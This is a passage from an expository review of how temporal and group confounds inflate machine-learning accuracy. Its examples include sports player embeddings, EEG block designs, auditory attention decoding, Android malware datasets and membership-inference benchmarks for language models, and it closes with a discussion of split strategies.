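- If the embeddings describe the players themselves, names should help about equally in both groups.
- If the embeddings mostly describe a season's circumstances, names should help with the players who stayed but do little for those who moved, or even make their predictions worse. This problem should be greater for the model trained on one season.
- If movement is mostly generic, names should help little in any of the comparisons.

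To check whether the models without names recognise line-ups, the researchers could also train a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts the team from a model's internal representation. A successful probe would show that the representation contains information about the team, but not that the model uses it. Testing the models on games with unfamiliar line-ups would give stronger evidence. If the model without names lost more accuracy on these games than the model with names, that would suggest it had relied on recognising familiar line-ups.

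Players who change teams are not a random sample, and many also change role, so the researchers would need to compare them with players of similar age and playing time who stayed. Even so, this test would be much more informative than another one within a single season.

### Models trained on more seasons

Alcorn and Nguyen contrast baller2vec with an earlier baseball model trained on several seasons of Major League data. In *(batter|pitcher)2vec*, Alcorn trained a network to predict the result of an at-bat, such as a strikeout or home run, from the identities of the batter and pitcher. The network was significantly more accurate than simpler approaches at predicting future at-bats between players who had not faced each other before. It also grouped similar players together, such as pitchers who rely on pitches with dramatic movement.

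The number of seasons is only one difference between the two models. Names are the main source of information in the baseball model, since it has no ten-player trajectories to infer them from. Batters also face many different pitchers, which helps separate the batter's effect from the pitcher's. The success of the baseball embeddings therefore doesn't show that more seasons would make names more useful in basketball.

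A search of preprints up to late 2026 found no multi-season tracking model that tests Alcorn and Nguyen's prediction, though teams, leagues and data companies may have run such tests privately. *CourtMotion* (Sela, Chertok and Wolf, 2025), one of baller2vec's more recent successors, still uses the same 631 games. Sela and colleagues added the positions of players' joints to an improved version of baller2vec, and reduced the error in predicting movement by 35% compared with their own run of that version without joints. They did not test their model without its player embeddings.

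A shortage of public data probably explains much of this. In *HoopMind*, Gong, Guo and Ding (2026) note that movement tracking is not published, so they used records of 4.23 million shots over 21 seasons. They trained a model with embeddings for the shooter and the defending team to predict whether a shot would go in, using seasons up to 2021–22, and tested it on 2023–24. It scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of shots. A simpler model without those identities scored 0.639. The two models also differ in other ways, so the small gain cannot be attributed to the identities alone.

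Football has multi-season models with player embeddings, although they use records of passes, shots and other events instead of continuous tracking. *EventGPT* uses five Premier League seasons and estimates how a player would perform in another team by swapping embeddings. For 2023–24, the model estimated Erling Haaland's contribution at 2.71 in his matches for Manchester City and 1.37 in Rasmus Højlund's matches for Manchester United. No real transfer was available to check this estimate. The test data also included the second halves of seasons whose first halves were in the training data, so many line-ups would have appeared in both.

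Hong and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether embeddings describe lasting qualities. They made separate embeddings for the same footballers in different seasons, then used a player's embedding from one season to search for the same player in another. The correct player came first in 9.2% of cases and was among the ten nearest in only 30.9%. With 1,090 players in the training seasons, this is still far better than chance, so the embeddings capture some lasting qualities. However, an embedding built from ordinary statistics did almost as well, placing the correct player among the ten nearest in 30.3% of cases.

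The figures could be this low because the embeddings recorded a lot about the player's team that year, because players changed their style or role between seasons, or because a single season gave too little data for a precise embedding. Comparing players who changed clubs with those who stayed would help separate these explanations, but Hong and colleagues report only the combined figures.

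## Brain recordings in which each class had its own time block

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The response to any single event is weak and mixed with slower changes unrelated to it. Voltages on the skin shift, electrodes make better or worse contact, and people move or stop paying attention. A short stretch of EEG therefore contains clues about when in the session it was recorded.

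In a *block design*, the experimenter shows all the pictures of one class together, then all the pictures of the next, so the time of recording identifies the class. A class that appears in only one block is like a basketball player who spends the whole season on one team, although the confound here is physical drift rather than the line-up. Unlike in basketball, a laboratory can repeat the experiment in another order.

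### A network that recognised 40 kinds of picture

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from less than half a second of EEG. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Earlier studies had involved at most 12 classes.

Six people each saw 2,000 photographs, 50 from each class. Each photograph appeared for half a second, and all 50 from a class appeared in one continuous block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. Spampinato and colleagues used 80% of the photographs for training and 10% for testing. A typical block therefore supplied about 40 training examples, recorded within seconds of its test examples.

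Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) argued in *Training on the test set?* that the network had learned to recognise the block. They ran the original code on the original data and got 93.7% accuracy. When they cut the input to a single millisecond, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen, accuracy was still 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over time, so a network that relied on that response should have needed more than one instant.

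Li and colleagues next held out whole blocks by training on five people and testing on the sixth. Holding out a block within one person would have left no training examples of that class from that person, because each person had seen each class in only one block. Accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 3.5%, about what guessing would give. This result alone is ambiguous, because EEG differs between people and even a genuine response to the pictures might not transfer from one person to another.

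Li and colleagues avoided that problem with new recordings, in which one person saw the same 2,000 photographs both in the original blocks and in random order with the same timing. Two standard classifiers identified the class almost perfectly from unfiltered recordings of the original blocks, but none of the five classifiers did better than guessing on the random-order recordings. Li and colleagues then gave all 50 pictures in each random-order block the same arbitrary label, regardless of what they showed, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% again.

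Much of the information about the block was in the slowest part of the signal. When Li and colleagues removed frequencies below 5 Hz from the original data, the original network's accuracy dropped from about 93% to 30%. That is still twelve times chance, and the dispute that followed was largely about where the remaining accuracy came from.

The shortcut also affected an image classifier that Spampinato and colleagues had trained to reproduce the network's output, which they regarded as the brain's representation of each picture. Li and colleagues replaced that output with random numbers that were similar for pictures of the same class, and the method worked at least as well.

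### The reply

Responding to the criticism in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues acknowledged that the original study had used unfiltered data by mistake and that slow drift had inflated its accuracy. They denied that drift explained all of the accuracy.

With proper filtering, Palazzo and colleagues' newest network still reached 48.8% over the 40 classes, and the original network reached 21.8%. Both figures come from activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second. They argued that activity this fast was unlikely to reflect slow drift, and that other research links it to attention and vision.

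They also criticised the new recordings. The original experiment had four sessions of about four minutes each, with rests between them, and used an eye tracker to check that people were looking at the screen. Li and colleagues recorded for more than 23 minutes and reported no breaks. People can become inattentive within eight minutes, so the long recordings may have contained a lot of drift and little response to the pictures. If so, the failure with random order would be weak evidence about the original data.

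Another objection was that Li and colleagues had trained a separate classifier for each person, whereas the original study pooled all six people. Pooling should make drift harder to exploit, because drift differs from person to person. It does not remove the shortcut, since every test picture still comes from a block that is also in the training data. When Palazzo and colleagues added a strong time pattern to their own recordings, pooling cut one network's accuracy from 66.8% to 8.7%, but several other networks could still exploit the pattern.

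Their most direct evidence came from the blank screens between blocks. Slow drift should continue for a few seconds after the pictures stop, so a network that relied on it should label a blank screen with the class shown just before or just after. A random guess would match one of those two classes 5% of the time. Four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%, including 8.1% for the network that had reached 48.8% on pictures.

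This makes it unlikely that a smooth drift continuing through both pictures and blanks produced most of the 48.8%. But the networks could still have relied on some other feature of a block that ended when the pictures did. For example, someone might tense their face or hold their eyes in a certain way during 25 seconds of similar pictures, then relax when the screen goes blank. The networks had also never trained on blank screens, and the switch from pictures to blanks might be enough to stop them recognising a block. Running the same test on unfiltered data, where both sides agree that drift raised accuracy, would help show whether the test can detect drift. If the networks failed on those blank screens too, it would be a poor detector.

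Palazzo and colleagues also recorded six people who saw 1,000 pictures each in random order. No network could identify the true class. Palazzo's best pooled network reached 15.8% on arbitrary block labels after the same filtering that Li and colleagues had used, compared with 40.5% for real classes in the original block-design data. Each person had 20 blocks, so guessing would score 5%. The blocks were therefore still recognisable after filtering, though much less so than in the recordings from Li's laboratory. A later version of Li and colleagues' study reported 53.3% for arbitrary block labels and 53.4% for real classes shown in blocks.

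The gap between 15.8% and 40.5% is the best argument that the original network used something besides block identity. But the original experiment also had twice as many pictures as the other, and its classes were divided among four sessions with rests between them. If the sessions were easy to tell apart, a network could narrow 40 classes to ten from the session alone.

### Changing the order, and 40,000 pictures

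A better test shows each class in more than one block. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) describe such a test from the same laboratory as Li's study, with one session for training and another for testing. Accuracy stayed misleadingly high when the classes came in the same order in both sessions, but fell to chance when the order changed. Ahmed and colleagues summarise the problem by writing that "the EEG signal encodes a clock". Holding out a whole session is therefore not enough if it presents the classes in the same order as the training session.

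Ahmed and colleagues ran their own experiment without giving each class its own time block. One man looked at 40,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, on ten recording days over half a year. Every run of 400 pictures contained ten from each class in random order, so the time of recording gave almost no information about the class. This also made it safe to split the data randomly, as they did.

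The two best classifiers scored 5.1% and 5.0%, significantly above the 2.5% expected from guessing. The other three, including the original network, did no better than chance. The best two needed at least half of the data to reach these scores, and Ahmed and colleagues doubted that anyone could collect much more data from one person.

The design addresses some of the objections to the earlier recordings. Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, with a one-second pause before the next. The averaged EEG showed a clear response to picture onset in all 100 runs, so the man was evidently looking. But runs still lasted 20 minutes, and his attention may have wandered. The study also covered only one person. It used little noise removal, so a better method might extract more information from the recordings.

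EEG seems to contain some information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but far less than the original result suggested. We can't tell from the original recordings how much of the 48.8% accuracy reflects the pictures, because each class was shown in its own block. Palazzo and colleagues maintain that showing pictures in blocks produces stronger and more consistent responses. That may be true, but the effect would have to explain most of the gap between 5% and 49%, and the test with a changed order shows no sign of it.

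### Recognising the trial in a listening task

A similar leak affects attempts to tell which of two speakers a listener is following. The eventual aim is a hearing aid that amplifies that voice. In a typical experiment, the listener follows the same speaker for a whole trial, and researchers cut the brain recording into windows of a few seconds. Every window from a trial has the same correct answer, so each trial is a time block containing only one class.

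In *CoupleFlow*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained two of their earlier decoders under two data splits, changing nothing else. In one split, they assigned overlapping five-second windows at random, so each trial contributed to both training and test data. In the other, they held out whole trials. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Decoder | Random windows | Whole trials held out | Difference, in points |
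|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven | Flow | 86.4% | 55.9% | 30.5 |
| KU Leuven | Envelope | 76.1% | 57.5% | 18.6 |
| DTU | Flow | 83.6% | 56.2% | 27.4 |
| DTU | Envelope | 74.4% | 57.7% | 16.7 |
| NJU | Flow | 86.0% | 54.5% | 31.5 |
| NJU | Envelope | 70.1% | 50.7% | 19.4 |

The flow decoder scored 86.0% on the NJU dataset, although it could not have matched the brain's response to the speech. Alavi and Williamson found that the EEG in that dataset does not line up in time with the sound.

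Many of these datasets also play the same stories in several trials, but Alavi and Williamson found that this hardly affected accuracy. The problem was having recordings from the same trial in both the training and test sets. When they held out whole trials but let the stories recur in training, accuracy was between 0.3 points lower and 2.0 points higher than with a split that also kept the stories separate, across four kinds of decoder and two datasets.

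Several published classifiers use only EEG, without the sound, to predict whether a listener is attending to the left or the right. Alavi and Williamson retrained three of them on a dataset recorded with 255 electrodes. When the test windows came from the end of each training trial, the classifiers scored about 99% from one second of EEG. On new trials with new stories, they scored between 41% and 47%. On most of the datasets tested, using five seconds of EEG instead of one barely helped. A decoder that follows speech should improve with longer windows because they contain more evidence, so the small gain suggests that the classifiers were recognising the trial.

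CoupleFlow, a new decoder, compares how the EEG and each voice vary over time, and by design it scores at chance when the EEG contains no information about the speech. On new stories from the KU Leuven dataset, it scored 60.5% with one second of EEG, 72.7% with five and 86.7% with twenty, so the EEG does contain such information.

White and Power (2023) point out in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* that researchers studying mental states also commonly cut long trials into short samples and shuffle them. Samples from the same trial resemble one another, so the resulting scores can exaggerate how well a classifier separates the states.

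### Mistakes that follow the order of recording

Sometimes a decoder's mistakes suggest that it relies on time. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier dataset in which people imagined writing letters in a block design. The decoder mostly confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, whereas a decoder that had learned the imagined movements should confuse letters that people write in similar ways. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, those neighbours were also next to each other in time. Ravishankar and colleagues state this condition explicitly, so the pattern suggests that the decoder relied on time but doesn't prove it.

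In the researchers' own experiment, four people wrote the letters L, V, O and W in random order. The researchers tested decoders on separate stretches of the recording, and the best one averaged 41.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Earlier block-designed studies had reported high accuracy, but their tasks were too different for the difference in accuracy to show how much the shortcut contributed.

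Order can also matter within a single trial. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) studied recordings in which people always rested, saw and heard a prompt, and then imagined saying it. A decoder could distinguish imagined speech from rest about 61% of the time, even in people it had not trained on. But it labeled the two seconds before the imagining began as imagined speech just as often. It had apparently learned to detect a recent prompt. Testing on new people could not reveal this, because the order was the same for everyone.

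### Why the size of the effect varies

Separating training and test data in time does not always lower accuracy much. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity. In *fNIRSAtlas*, Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026) tested ten models on 23 fNIRS tasks, such as telling mental arithmetic from rest. They first shuffled each person's trials before splitting them, then repeated the test with the trials divided into five consecutive blocks, holding out one block at a time. Mean accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.068). Adeika and Osuagwu found a similarly small gap for five imagined phrases, with 32.7% accuracy on shuffled trials and 31.5% on an unseen block.

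The main reason for the variation is how closely class and block are tied together. Suppose a model recognises every block perfectly but knows nothing else. The best it can do is name the most common class in each block, so

accuracy = average share of the most common class in a block

A classifier that recognises only the block can reach 100% accuracy when all the pictures in a block belong to one class. With a 70:30 mix of two classes in each block, it can reach 70%. When the two classes are equally common in every block, it can reach only 50%, which is no better than guessing. In Li's random-order experiment, the blocks were almost perfectly recognisable, but this did not help a classifier identify the pictures.

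In most of the fNIRS tasks, every part of the recording had a fairly similar mix of classes. The four tasks with the most uneven mixes accounted for most of the drop, and without them the average fell by only 0.3 points. The largest drop was in a finger-tapping task, from 63.7% to 51.4%, where guessing would score 50%. In that task and one other, the mix of classes differed sharply between recording sessions, so a model could have gained accuracy by recognising the session, and no split of the data can fully correct for that. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo caution that the drop may also be partly due to holding out consecutive blocks, which leaves the model with an uneven mix of classes.

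The effect also depends on how easy the blocks are to recognise. The fNIRS processing removed slow drift and subtracted the signal level just before each trial, which makes a trial's position in the recording harder to infer. Filtering had a large effect in the picture experiments too, but it did not eliminate the shortcut. Ravishankar and colleagues expect that filtering will usually fail to eliminate it, and recommend changing the order of the experiment over cleaning up the data afterwards.

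How much a shortcut raises accuracy also depends on the strength of the genuine signal. In one of the mental arithmetic tasks, the models averaged 92.6% with shuffled trials and 91.7% with consecutive blocks. They could already do the task well, so a shortcut could add little. When there were 40 classes of picture and the response to each was very weak, a shortcut could supply nearly all the accuracy.

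Some models benefit from shortcuts more than others. In the listening task, the flow decoder lost about 27 to 32 points when Alavi and Williamson held out whole trials, while the envelope decoder lost 17 to 19. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* compares four classifiers on three EEG datasets about mental workload. The classifiers that fit their training data most closely tended to score highest when blocks were divided between training and test data, but they did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, when blocks were kept whole. A random split can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong model as well as to overrate it. In the fNIRS benchmark, where the leak was small, the ranking of the ten models barely changed.

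## Security datasets in which the two classes come from different dates

In some security datasets, the two classes come from different years, much as each class of picture in the original EEG experiment had its own time block. For example, a malware detector trained on malicious apps from 2011 and harmless apps from 2020 can tell them apart by their age. Testing the detector on later apps will not necessarily expose this shortcut, because the malicious apps in the test may also be older than the harmless ones.

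### How an app reveals its date

Android malware detectors often look at the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. These change as Android changes. Google added its mobile advertising component to Android's standard services in 2013, so an app from 2011 is unlikely to contain it. In 2017 Google began discouraging developers from calling a function that returns the phone's identification number, so newer apps call it less. Neither feature makes an app malicious, but a detector can use both to separate old malware from new harmless apps.

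The date gap usually comes from how researchers collect apps. Most malware collections are not updated after release, while anyone can download current harmless apps from Google Play. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) could date both classes of apps for six published detectors, and the malware was generally older in all six. One study combined malware from 2010 to 2016 with harmless apps from 2019 and reported 98.7% accuracy.

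### Three rules and a measure of decay

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much the choice of dates affects such results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and scored detectors by

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

where "caught" and "missed" count malicious apps and "false alarms" counts harmless ones. A perfect detector scores 1.

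The malware detector Drebin scored 0.91 with a random split, but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. A second detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Much of both drops may be ordinary distribution shift, because new families of malware keep appearing and a random split puts examples of nearly every family into the training set.

In another of their experiments, the test malware was again later than the training malware, but the malicious and harmless apps came from different periods. Drebin scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, well above their scores when the dates of the two classes matched. The sets contained apps from different months, so the comparison isn't exact, but the date gap between the classes seems to have hidden much of the decline.

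Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test slot, such as a month, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same stretch of time. The same should hold in training, or the detector may learn the date.
3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which they estimated at about 10% for Android.

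The rule about the share of malware matters even when the dates are right, because F1 depends on that share. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless apps. In a test with 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it catches 80 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. With 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, the same detector gets 0.89. Pendlebury and colleagues found a much larger effect for a version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware. Its F1 was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were.

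They also introduced *area under time* (AUT), which summarises how well a detector holds up as its training data age:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f₍N−1₎ + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Here f₁ is the score in the first test month, and N is the number of months. Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 over four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.55 and 0.3, so its AUT is 1.65/3, or 0.55. A detector that scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 also has an AUT of 0.55. The first is better for a company that retrains every two months, and the second is better for one that rarely retrains, so the monthly scores are still worth checking.

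Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a deep neural network 0.64, although Drebin beat the network in the first few months. MaMaDroid's best published score was the highest of the three. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) later extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, and to Windows programs and PDF files. They found less drift in the Windows programs and PDF files. As with the encrypted-traffic classifiers, a low AUT could reflect either a shortcut or a change in the malware.

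### Widening the gap on purpose

Liu and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by controlling the dates of each class. They collected 3,000 malicious apps from each year between 2010 and 2020, along with harmless apps from the same years. They then trained Drebin on five combinations of these apps, each with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, using random splits. For every prediction, they checked whether the ten most influential features included one that Google had added to Android over the years.

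| Malware from | Harmless apps from | Accuracy | Malware with an added feature in the top ten | Harmless apps with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% | 33% | 49% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% | 14% | 11% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% | 48% | 67% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% | 18% | 90% |

Accuracy was highest when the classes came from different years, regardless of which was newer. In those cases, the added features mattered mainly for the newer class. Drebin used the advertising component as a sign of whichever class was newer, malware or harmless apps.

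Liu and colleagues also counted features that Google had removed or discouraged, but these are weaker evidence. One of them was in the top ten for 84% of malware when the malware was old and the harmless apps were new, and for 83% when both classes covered all eleven years.

In the most convincing test, the researchers trained Drebin on old malware and new harmless apps, then had it classify new malware and old harmless apps. It got 14% right, and 10% when they reversed the experiment, while guessing would get 50%. A detector that failed to recognise unfamiliar apps should have scored near 50%. To do so much worse, Drebin must have relied on something that indicated the wrong class once the dates were swapped.

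To study the effect of the gap's size, Liu and colleagues paired malware from 2010 with harmless apps from one year at a time, from 2010 to 2020. They tested Drebin, a neural network called XMal, and several standard classifiers whose predictions they explained by fitting a simple model around each example. As the gap widened, F1 tended to rise and added features became more important for identifying harmless apps. Both results held at malicious-to-harmless ratios of 4:1, 1:1 and 1:4.

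Using fewer features did not prevent this. XMal uses only 154 features, yet it reached 98% accuracy with malware from 2010–2012 and harmless apps from 2018–2020. Some features that were not on the researchers' list of additions to Android were also influential only when the harmless apps were recent. Many features seem to reveal a little about an app's date, so a detector could probably still use the date after the obvious ones were removed.

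### Newer malware datasets

In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found that 95% of the Android malware datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations. This figure doesn't measure how many datasets have a date gap between classes, because the recommendations also cover matters such as dataset size, where the apps come from, and how many antivirus programs must flag an app before it counts as malware.

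The audit shows that following the rules in *TESSERACT* is not enough. APIGraph and Transcendent both follow them and overlap from 2014 to 2018, but five detectors all scored higher on APIGraph. Its harmless apps came from Google Play and its malware from a separate archive, so a detector could learn an app's source even when the dates matched. APIGraph also required 15 antivirus programs to flag an app as malware, compared with four for Transcendent, which may have left it with easier cases.

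The recorded dates may also be wrong. Attackers can easily change the date stored in an app's code, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Many researchers instead use the date when someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Chow and colleagues found that this date was a poor guide to the month in which an app appeared on Google Play. The two classes in a dataset can therefore have matching recorded dates but still come from different periods.

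Some recent datasets avoid an obvious gap in years. *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) uses 40,000 apps from 2021 to 2024, with nine harmless apps for each malicious one, and tests only on apps from 2024. But the main archive, AndroZoo, had too little recent malware, so the researchers took more from another archive. This helps align the dates but introduces a difference in source between the classes. *McNdroid* (2026) takes both classes from AndroZoo alone, with 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025.

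### Dating a text instead of recognising it

*Membership inference* means testing whether a text was in a model's training data. People use it to check whether a model was trained on copyrighted books or on the exam questions later used to test it. Most methods assume that a model predicts text from its training data better than other text. The simplest method labels a text a "member" of the training data if the model assigns it a high enough probability.

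To evaluate a method, researchers need texts that were in the training data and similar texts that were not. Many companies keep their training data secret, so researchers have often relied on dates to label the texts. The widely used test set WikiMIA takes Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. These labels are plausible for a model trained between those dates, but the two classes also come from different dates, as they did in the malware experiment.

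A method can distinguish texts by date even if it uses only the model's probabilities. A model trained in 2021 will tend to assign low probabilities to the text of an article about a 2023 event, because the names and events are new. It may assign higher probabilities to an article about a 2015 event, even if it never trained on that article, because other texts in its training data covered the event.

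*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight such datasets with *blind baselines*, predictors that lack the information a task is supposed to require, in this case access to the language or image model. One baseline looked for dates in the text and predicted "member" if all of them fell before a threshold. Another learned from word counts alone. A third looked for words and short phrases that were much more common among members.

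The table compares them with the best published methods, which did use the model. AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. The other measure is the share of members found when the predictor wrongly accepts only 1% or 5% of non-members, and guessing would find 1% or 5% of members respectively.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published method | Blind baseline |
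|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Members found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

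Some of the margins are too small to show that the blind baseline is better than the published methods. It matters more that the baseline beats guessing, by a wide margin in most of the datasets. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in the text fell before 2023 found 52.3% of members, more than any published method did.

Bringing the dates closer together reduced the problem but did not remove it. One arXiv dataset compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and its name was about 25 times as common in the March papers. In the Gutenberg dataset, all the books were first published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members were added to the online library later than the members. By then the library had changed the format of its file headers, including a link ending that went from ".htm" to ".html".

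LAION-MI, a set of image captions, has a different flaw. Its creators translated the non-member captions into English, and the translations lack unusual characters that some member captions contain.

### What a blind baseline proves

If a blind baseline, which makes predictions without using the model, does well on a dataset, a high score on that dataset is not evidence that a method can detect membership. This invalidates the evaluation, but it does not prove that any particular method relies only on dates. A method might find real traces of training and still score below a good date classifier. Subtracting the blind score from the method's score would not isolate those traces, since both might identify the same texts for different reasons.

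When Das and colleagues say existing methods perform "worse than chance", they mean worse than a prediction made without the model, not worse than a coin toss.

The same problem affects methods that look inside the model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses an earlier probe that had an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. Its creators also tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on part of a dataset, with the rest as non-members. It scored 0.540 for items that appeared once in training and 0.519 for those that appeared twice. The models and texts were different, so dates may not explain the whole drop.

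Some researchers kept using the flawed datasets after these problems became known. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) used WikiMIA and BookMIA in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* to test a method that asks a model to continue a text many times, then measures how closely the results match the real continuation. They acknowledged the difference in dates, but said these were among the only datasets available for OpenAI's closed models, whose training data are not public.

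They also built a harder dataset from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-4, their method's AUC was 0.57 on this dataset, down from 0.84 on an updated version of WikiMIA. The drop could be because topics no longer revealed the date, but two versions of an article also share text, which makes them harder to tell apart even for a method that detects real memorisation. For the largest version of LLaMA, an older model from Meta, the AUC was 0.64 on both datasets, so the effect of dates may vary a lot between models.

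Same-article pairs do not guarantee a clean test either, because a 2024 edit can mention 2024 events. *FiMMIA* (2025) ran checks without the target model on several recent test sets, including one from Hallinan and colleagues, and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) describes the same problem for models that handle images and text, since pictures collected at different times can look different.

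### Comparing texts from the same period

Models with public training data allow a better test. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of language models that were trained on shuffled text in a known order. For copies of the models saved partway through training, they counted texts already used in training as members and texts not yet used as non-members. Because the text was shuffled, the two groups differed only by chance, in date and in everything else, much like the pictures shown in random order in the EEG experiments.

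Blind baselines scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published methods, tested on models of five sizes, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. Wang and colleagues note that training many additional models for comparison, which takes far more computation, has succeeded elsewhere.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, instead matched members and non-members directly. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and covered nine kinds of text from three stages of training:

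1. They took possible non-members from the same sources as the training data, such as text that the developers had held back or rejected.
2. They discarded any text in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences also appeared in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. A search procedure then chose members that resembled the remaining non-members in wording and total length and, where timestamps were available, in the average and spread of their dates.

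Where the developers had selected text by quality, Shi and colleagues took members from just above the quality cutoff and non-members from just below it. The two groups' average dates differed by one day for research papers and four days for mathematical web pages. Only three of the nine kinds of text had dates that could be matched, but matching the wording should also have removed many clues to the date. A blind classifier using word counts scored between 0.48 and 0.52, which is good evidence that the vocabulary was well matched, although word counts do not capture differences in word order.

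Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods, and the best average AUC was 0.68. One of the simplest methods reached this score. It divides the model's prediction error by the text's compressed size, to account for some texts being easier to predict. The 15 methods that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58.

These scores are higher than those on Pythia, largely because of a few collections of mathematics problems. Eight of the more effective methods averaged 0.86 on those collections and 0.59 on everything else, including 0.50 on research papers. Some membership signal remained after the dates were matched, but little for most kinds of text.

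Shi and colleagues also made a version in which they chose members at random, without matching quality, dates or wording. This changed the AUC of individual methods by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of a method based on the model's prediction error rose by 0.29, while the AUC of the version that adjusts for compressed size fell by 0.31. A poorly matched dataset can therefore make a method look better or worse. The experiment changed all three kinds of matching at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from dates.

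## Tests that show whether a model relies on the period

Researchers can test for a period shortcut by changing how they split the data, training on shuffled labels, trying to recover the team or date from a model, or editing the inputs and checking whether the predictions change. These tests provide different kinds of evidence, and most are hard to interpret without a second comparison.

### Holding out whole seasons, players or teams

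A random split puts examples from the same game, team and season on both sides. To prevent this, a researcher can keep all the examples from a group together and hold out the whole group. The choice of group determines what the score estimates:

| Held out | The score estimates accuracy on | What can still inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | More moments from the same games | Anything shared within a game |
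| Whole games | Other games in the same season | Line-ups, coaches, the season's style |
| A player | A player new to the model | The player's team, if teammates are in the training data |
| A team | A team new to the model | The style of the whole league that season |
| A later season | The next season | Players who are still on the same team |

Even a good score on a later season doesn't rule out a shortcut. If four-fifths of players stay with their clubs, a model that doesn't distinguish players from their teams will still predict most of them well. Reporting the score separately for players who moved would help reveal the problem.

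Holding out players works only for models that don't need player identities as input. The version of baller2vec that uses them, for example, would have no trained embedding for a held-out player.

For forecasting, researchers often use a *walk-forward* test. For example, they train on seasons 1 to 3 and test on season 4, then train on seasons 1 to 4 and test on season 5. Some drop older seasons as they add new ones. In *H-VAEP and H-xT* (2026), Broermann, Mueller and colleagues rated handball players in three German seasons, each time with a model trained only on the season before.

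Using several test seasons reduces the effect of an unusual one, such as the season that the Bundesliga finished without spectators. The boundaries between training and test data should also fall between seasons. Most European football leagues play from August to May, so a split on 1 January puts nearly the same line-ups in both sets.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they have many recordings of each person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives a hypothetical example with ten recordings from each of four people, whose individual walking speeds never change. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2 metres per second.

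If the researcher splits the recordings at random, a classifier can match each test recording to the same person's training recordings and get every diagnosis right. If the researcher holds out whole people instead, accuracy falls to about 50%, because one healthy person is slow like the patients and one patient is fast like the healthy people. Of 62 published studies that used repeated measurements for diagnosis, 28 had split the data by recording.

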